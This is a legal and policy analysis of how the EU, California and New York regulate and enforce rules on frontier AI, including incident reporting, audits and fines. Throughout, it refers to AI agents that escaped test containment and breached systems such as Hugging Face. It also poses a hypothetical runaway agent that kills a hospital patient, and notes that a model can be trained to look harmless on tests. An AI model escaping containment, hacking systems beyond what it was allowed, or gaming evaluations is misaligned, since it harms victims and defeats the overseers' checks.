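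Common practice among frontier developers is more useful to a plaintiff than to a defendant. If nearly every developer monitors its agents live and one doesn't, a hospital whose computers were damaged by that developer's agent can cite the difference against it. If no developer monitors agents live, the defendant can cite that in its defense, but a court might still decide that they all should. In either case, the hospital must also show that the lack of live monitoring caused its loss.

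Data protection and consumer law often require "reasonable security", and non-binding guidance can help determine what that means. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, sued the company for poor security. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what the law required. In 2015 an appeals court rejected this argument, partly because an FTC guidebook, though it created no legal duty, had advised against many of the practices at issue.

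Lawyers writing in the National Law Review in July 2026 argued that federal action on AI and recent AI-driven attacks are changing what counts as reasonable security. They cite a report on an attacker who used AI agents to finish an extortion campaign in under 72 hours, when it would once have taken weeks. A company that checks its security alerts every Monday might have caught the slower attack in time but would probably miss the faster one. The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about how courts and regulators will apply the term "reasonable security".

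British financial regulators have applied existing duties to frontier AI. On 15 May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement telling banks and other regulated firms to plan for attacks that use frontier models. They said boards should understand the risk and firms should be able to fix more vulnerabilities, and faster. In a footnote, the authorities stressed that they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

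Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, nevertheless advises firms to take the statement seriously. The FCA's rules already require sound governance, risk management and controls, and Baker McKenzie expects supervisors to judge those controls against a more dangerous environment. For example, a supervisor who accepted a bank repairing serious software flaws once a month in 2023 might not accept that now, even though the rule that the bank's controls must be adequate hasn't changed.

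The statement also asks firms to consider AI-enabled defences. Baker McKenzie finds it unclear whether this applies to every firm or only to those that use frontier AI, and recommends that all firms record why they did or didn't adopt such defences. A bank that follows this advice can show its supervisor that record after a breach.

Consumer law can also penalise a company for breaking a voluntary promise. The FTC has brought cases against companies for misleading customers by falsely claiming to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary transatlantic scheme for protecting personal data. An AI developer that advertises independent safety audits but never commissions one could face a similar case.

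### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also most likely to have legal consequences through deception law. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord fits on one page and creates no new regulatory requirements. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They promised outside assessments, board oversight and an internal team responsible for checking that controls work and problems get fixed.

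Some of the promises are surprisingly strong. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a commitment to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A single repeat of the Hugging Face breach would violate its literal wording. But a court might treat the commitment as a statement of aims, particularly because the accord did not advertise a product. A company that repeated the commitment in its sales material would be easier to sue.

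Other promises are too vague to enforce. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could claim to have worked with an independent evaluator whether it hired experts to read agent transcripts for three months or paid a consultant to spend an afternoon reviewing its policies.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and wrote that it "may make sense" to turn their commitments into law as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act with many of the same principles, and that California has enacted laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. The law firm also warns that the regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies, alleging that they coordinated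 to "pace" development, so even a voluntary safety standard can create legal risk for the companies that agree on it.

Secrecy can also limit a standard's influence. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026) asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that supports his executive order of 2 June. The government has good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, but a court can't easily judge a developer's care against criteria it can't read, and a foreign regulator can't copy them.

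The table shows how these legal routes apply to one hypothetical case. A developer restarts a runaway agent without checking that its containment works, and the agent damages a hospital's computers. The example assumes that each document in the table calls for this check.

| Document that calls for the check | Who could act against the developer | Main point to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, if the developer signed it | AI Office | The developer failed in its duties under Article 55 |
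| EU harmonised standard | AI Office | The same, but the developer has lost the presumption it could have had |
| The developer's framework under SB 53 | California's Attorney General | The developer departed from its own text |
| October 2026 federal practices | The hospital, for negligence | Reasonable care required the check, and skipping it caused the damage |
| White House accord | Possibly the FTC | The developer misled customers about its safety measures |

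The hospital could also cite any of the other four documents as evidence in a negligence claim.

### Can practice settle what a law means?

Legislators often choose open terms such as "adequate" or "state of the art" because they can't predict how the technology will develop. One view is that shared standards gradually fix the meaning of these terms. This view fits Article 55, since nobody can determine the state of the art in testing without looking at how the best testers work. If every leading developer gives agents 100 million tokens on a cyber range, a provider that stops at 2.5 million will struggle to defend its method.

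Matching statutes can have a similar effect. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that states can create a "de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. He calls this reverse federalism because the states set the direction before Congress does. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, so a court ruling on "loss of control" in one state could persuade judges in the other two.

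The opposing view is that standards can't bind regulators or courts, however many companies follow them. Its best argument is that voters elected the legislators who chose the AI Act's four kinds of serious harm, but not the experts who drafted the Code. If the Code could add cybersecurity breaches as a fifth kind, its drafters would in effect be amending the Act. A company that never signed the Code should also be able to find its legal duties in the law itself. Large developers also shape common practice, so if common practice set the legal standard, they could lower their own obligations by all being equally careless. *T.J. Hooper* guards against this by allowing courts to find a whole industry's practice negligent.

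Few disputes reach a court. A developer facing repeated questions from the AI Office may find it cheaper to follow the Code than to litigate for years. The Commission's interpretation could then guide the industry for a long time without any judge having approved it.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because common practice can clarify a vague term but can't remove an explicit condition. It could strongly influence how courts interpret "reasonable", "adequate" or "without undue delay". But even if every developer voluntarily reported every theft of model weights, a Californian court would have no vague term to reinterpret, because SB 53 expressly makes a theft reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury.

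### When a measurable rule misses its purpose

A third position is that a common standard may lead the law in the wrong direction. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, notes that lawmakers often can't write their real purpose into a rule, so they use a proxy that is easier to define or measure. The rule fails when the proxy doesn't match the purpose.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned countries from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that sent missiles into an orbital path and brought them down before they had gone round the Earth once. Since an object is not in orbit until it has done so, the system complied with the treaty, even though it could attack from space and avoid America's early warning radar.

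A 1992 American law failed in a similar way. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common and required manufacturers to pay royalties on devices that copied "digital musical recordings". The definition excluded music stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law didn't cover the device, and acknowledged that this would make the law largely ineffective.

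A proxy can also cover too much. Read literally, the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, made it a crime to violate a website's terms of service or use a work computer for personal reasons. Prosecutors charged several people on that basis before the courts interpreted the law more narrowly.

Rules on AI incidents risk covering too little or too much. SB 53's main proxy for a serious loss of control is physical injury, which does not cover the Hugging Face breach. A rule that counted every unsanctioned action by an agent would be too broad. Test scores are also proxies, and a developer could train a model to look harmless on a standard test without making it any safer.

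A poor definition or test does more harm when more states adopt it. If only one state uses a poor definition, officials elsewhere may still hear about an incident it leaves out, but if three states share the definition, all three will miss the incident. A harmonised standard could do even more harm, because a provider that passed a misleading test would be presumed to have complied with the law.

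However, this is a weak argument against using proxies at all. LawAI borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a crude substitute for "drive safely", but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it. A rule telling developers to "report worrying incidents" would be harder to enforce, because each company would decide for itself what was worrying. LawAI recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing them often, and stating each rule's purpose clearly in its text. The European Commission can correct its computing threshold faster than California can, because it doesn't need new legislation.

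### Accepting another country's tests and reports

Even countries with different laws could spare developers some duplicated work. Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts certain tests or reports made for the other. Harmonisation goes further and makes the rules alike. The paper *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds strong benefits from international approaches to model evaluations and incident monitoring, but lower or mixed benefits for data privacy.

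Medicines offer a precedent. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed in principle to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement had little practical effect until they revised it in 2017. American officials then had to assess the inspectors of every EU country, which they finished in 2019. Cyber tests would be harder to recognise because frontier models change much faster than factories.

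If the AI Office wanted to accept the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra, it would first need to know whether OpenAI sold the same version in Europe. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists other details that testers should disclose, including the model's tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Those checks were important here because a configuration mistake had made the test range easier than its designers intended.

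The AI Office would also need to decide whether the test met European expectations. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. The British testing lasted only from 10 to 13 November. The AI Office might accept the result as good evidence of the model's hacking ability but still ask for more testing of its other risks.

To recognise each other's incident reports, jurisdictions would need an agreed form, protection for confidential details, and legal authority to accept a foreign report. California's equivalence clause covers only federal documents, so a report to the EU AI Office can't replace one to California under that clause. Even full recognition would not make the same events reportable in both places.

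OpenAI is among the strongest advocates of common rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, calls for "harmonized frameworks for frontier lab transparency and accountability". The company also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI models and products. A developer could then give the same evidence to several customers or authorities. This would save OpenAI money, but it would also save smaller companies money and make results easier for regulators to compare.

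Harmonisation can also limit what a government may add. Lehane wants states to adopt only a short list of common elements, and warns that extra provisions could produce a confusing patchwork. If states followed that advice strictly, a state that wanted developers to report near misses might have to wait for the others to agree. But the common list can grow. Illinois added independent audits to the model set by California and New York, and Lehane now includes audits among the essential elements.

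Lehane hopes a national American standard will become the basis for a global one. He cites a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. Many governments might join to get the best models. It is less certain whether their regulators would rely on American test results, because the US institute had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

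## How regulators have begun to enforce the rules

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, and California's Attorney General has been able to sue large developers under SB 53 since January. By early December, the Commission had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened proceedings against either, and California's Attorney General had announced an investigation of OpenAI.

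### The European procedure

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, enforcement can begin with a "structured dialogue" between the AI Office and a provider, before the Commission sends a request for information. The request can cover documents that the AI Act already obliges the provider to keep, or anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. It must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request or answering incompletely, even if the provider has broken no other rule.

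If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under *Article 92* of the AI Act, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Office to demand the same access as the provider's own employees, including to the model's weights. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the connection, so a provider can't make its model look weak by slowing it down. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did.

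Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. It can ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider instead offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

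The provision on compliance steps omits Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. If a provider reports incidents late but an evaluation of its model raises no concern, the Commission may therefore have no obvious corrective measure less severe than restricting the model.

The European Commission could still fine a provider of general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the grounds include breaking the Act's relevant provisions, giving misleading information and disobeying a request for corrective measures.

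Before fining a provider, the Commission must notify it of the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's whole file, but the provider's own staff see only documents with other parties' secrets removed. The Commission can ask questions or test a model without opening formal proceedings. In an emergency, it can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if the evidence at first sight shows a breach.

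The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If a provider filed a report late, in June 2027, the Commission would have until June 2032 to fine it, but a request for information in May 2032 would extend the deadline to May 2037. If the provider never filed the report, the Commission could argue that the breach was continuing and that the five years had not started.

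A separate procedure applies to AI systems, as opposed to models, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission published draft procedural rules for it on 12 October. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people there under this procedure, but Articles 91 to 93 mention neither power. The dispute over whether escaped agents are models or systems could therefore also affect how the AI Office gathers evidence.

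### The first requests and the staff behind them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its powers began. According to Mondaq, the office used one set to ask about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

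The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the safety requests went to developers of the most advanced models. According to Constantin, one question was whether their models ran in environments the models could not escape. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Whether a company received a request therefore does not show whether the AI Office thought it was complying.

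Shortly before its powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes Virkkunen as telling a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission.

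Forty people can examine a few cases in depth, but testing every new frontier model as well would be much harder. AISI needed five months just to build its Zero Energy range. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help with evaluations, but it still needs staff who can judge their work.

### Investigation or formal proceedings?

In October several outlets reported, based on a Euronews story, that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agent breaches. Constantin wrote in The Next Web that the outlet had not independently verified the story. According to Euronews, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Punto Informatico wrote that the Commission had opened an investigation.

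In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. "Investigating" is a fair description of asking formal questions, but it can also suggest that the Commission had opened the proceedings that precede a fine, which it had not yet done. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January 2027.

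*L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the small French technology site KultureGeek, adds that each company had received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November. It reports that the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and how OpenAI and Anthropic had since changed their risk assessments.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would be a different charge from failing to report an incident. The Commission could win such a case, or lose it because of the research exemption, without anyone deciding what counts as a serious incident.

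The timing of the breaches could also complicate a fine. Agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the Act's duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct that month would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

The scientific panel, whose members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and how well developers can monitor them, according to the European Commission. A formal alert from the panel would give the AI Office a clearer reason to evaluate a model.

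### American enforcers

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to Mission Local. A state official testified that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That testimony does not bind Bonta or a court, though OpenAI would certainly cite it.

Bonta may not need to show that the breach was reportable. Gluck explains that the penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies if a large developer fails to publish a required document or doesn't follow its own safety framework. Bonta could, for example, ask whether OpenAI's framework allowed staff to let a test continue after the 27 June security alert. Mission Local does not say which law he is relying on, so his investigation might concern SB 53, consumer protection law or both.

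New York's Attorney General can sue under the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. According to Gluck, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Attorney General can also ask a court to order a developer to comply. The state's Department of Financial Services enforces a separate duty to register. A large developer that doesn't file, or files false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

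A full year without filing would cost $365,000 in fines, less than a thousandth of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large. But a large developer is not allowed to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing, and stopping would cost it far more than the fine. Large developers must also pay the programme's running costs, so New York's supervision should depend less on annual budget decisions than federal testing does.

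The Federal Trade Commission is conducting its own investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the FTC would probably have to rely on its power to act against misleading claims.

The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them by passing a federal law, and courts can strike them down if they conflict with federal law or the Constitution. Earlier in 2025 Congress had considered a moratorium on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

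The states continued despite the order, and New York opened its registration portal almost a year later. But developers can't be sure the state duties will last, and a federal law could replace them with stronger or weaker ones. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without creating its own reporting duty, a developer that lost control of an agent might have no specific duty to tell any American authority, even if somebody died.

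Some critics of state regulation want stricter federal rules. Congressman Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing California's SB 1047 because federal regulation would be better. He wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the OpenAI incident.

### Who judges an audit

Outside auditors may sometimes judge whether a developer has followed its framework before government officials do. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with validating AI auditors, encourage outside checks but don't require every frontier developer to commission one.

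An auditor can report that a developer skipped a promised test or kept poor records, but can't impose a penalty or settle what "loss of control" means. The Attorney General has to decide whether an unfavorable audit justifies a lawsuit, and a court may disagree with the auditor. A developer that promised little could pass easily, so a favorable audit is not conclusive either.

Independence is another difficulty. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient if it wants more work. When the European Commission appoints its own evaluators, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the best-qualified people. Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra and was Anthropic's testing partner during the three breaches, according to KultureGeek. The Commission could still consider appointing it, but OpenAI's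 rivals, and perhaps Anthropic's, would have an obvious reason to object.

The scope of the audit may matter even more than who pays for it. METR's investigators were independent of OpenAI but agreed not to judge its safeguards. An audit law needs to specify what the auditor can see. Otherwise, a developer could commission a technically accurate report on the least troubling part of its work.

### One missed report in three jurisdictions

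Orrin, a hypothetical frontier developer with $50 billion in worldwide turnover, has signed the Code of Practice and sells its model in the EU, California and New York. On 1 March 2027, Orrin learns that it lost control of an agent, which shut down hospital equipment, and that a patient died as a result.

This incident, unlike a theft of credentials, must be reported under all three sets of rules. Orrin has until 4 March to report it in New York, 11 March in the EU and 16 March in California. It tells nobody, and a newspaper reveals the death in June.

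| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Who decides on a penalty | European Commission, subject to appeal in the EU's courts | A state court | A state court |
| What the authority must show | A breach that was intentional or negligent | A failure to report as SB 53 requires | A failure to report as the RAISE Act requires |
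| Maximum penalty for one violation | $1.5 billion | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| Other possible orders | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None in SB 53's penalty provision | A court order to comply |

The European maximum is 3% of Orrin's $50 billion turnover, or $1.5 billion. The €15 million alternative matters only for providers with annual turnover below €500 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 1/1,500 of the European maximum and 0.002% of Orrin's turnover. Even if agents had killed patients in 40 hospitals and a court counted 40 violations, California's maximum would be $40 million, less than 3% of the EU's.

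The result could also depend on what Orrin knew. Suppose it knew its agent was in the hospital's network, but its lawyers wrongly concluded after a careful inquiry that a power cut had caused the shutdown. Orrin might have breached its duty in the EU, because the Code requires a report if a causal link is reasonably likely. But the Commission couldn't fine Orrin unless the mistake was at least negligent.

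SB 53 has no similar condition for a failure to report. Orrin would argue instead that it had not yet "discovered" an incident, and a court could consider how serious the violation was when setting the penalty. In New York, Orrin's own conclusion would matter less because of the "reasonable belief" test.

The standard of proof may differ too. In an ordinary civil case in either state, the Attorney General has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The EU's courts have not yet set the standard for Article 101. In competition cases, they expect the Commission to produce precise and consistent evidence, and they give the company the benefit of any remaining doubt. If they took the same approach here, ambiguous agent logs could be enough in California but not in the EU.

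All three authorities also have discretion over how to respond. The Commission might accept better monitoring and close the case without a fine, while California's Attorney General sues and New York's does nothing. Orrin could then pay $1 million in California and nothing in the EU, even though the EU's maximum fine is much higher.

### Cooperation or a ruling

Regulators have good reason to start with cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the Commission early notice of their breaches, and officials expected more information from them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Companies would probably be less forthcoming if they expected a fine for every disclosure. The AI Office also has to learn how the latest agents escape, and the developers have most of the evidence. A conversation that leads a developer to repair its test environment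 in a week would protect potential victims sooner than a decision several years later.

The Commission makes a similar argument about the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms. Critics accuse it of acting too hesitantly, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it aims to improve services rather than impose penalties on principle. It had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies between €120 million and €550 million. It also closed one case against Meta after the company promised changes, including an easier way to report illegal content.

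Formal enforcement under the same law can be slow. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings that covered scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and it announced preliminary findings 32 months later, in December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*). At the same pace, proceedings against OpenAI that began in January 2027 would reach preliminary findings in September 2029, long after developers had replaced the models involved.

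But cooperation can leave other companies unsure what the rules require. If the AI Office privately tells OpenAI that an escaped agent is reportable, Google and Mistral AI may never learn this, and a court has no decision to review. Binding commitments also apply only to the company that offered them. If a case ends with such commitments, nobody has to decide whether the research exemption covers a model that escapes a test.

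Victims have little formal role in this process. According to Mondaq, the EU AI Act gives downstream providers, the businesses that build products on a model, the right to complain to the AI Office. If an agent stole an accounting firm's passwords, the firm would have this right only if it also built products on a model. The RAISE Act doesn't let private individuals sue for violations. A victim who thinks officials have been too lenient may have to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence.

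Cooperation has worked reasonably well for obtaining early warnings, but it has done much less to clarify the law. If the Euronews account is right, cooperation also didn't get the AI Office all the information it needed. Political pressure makes private talks harder to defend. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase tensions. If the Commission settles with OpenAI without explaining why, outsiders won't know whether it did so because the company fixed its safeguards or because Washington objected.

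The Commission could reduce this uncertainty without imposing a large fine by publishing a short decision that states whether the Act covers escaped test models and which facts made an incident serious. The decision could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. OpenAI could then challenge the interpretation in court, and other developers would know in the meantime what the Commission expected of them.
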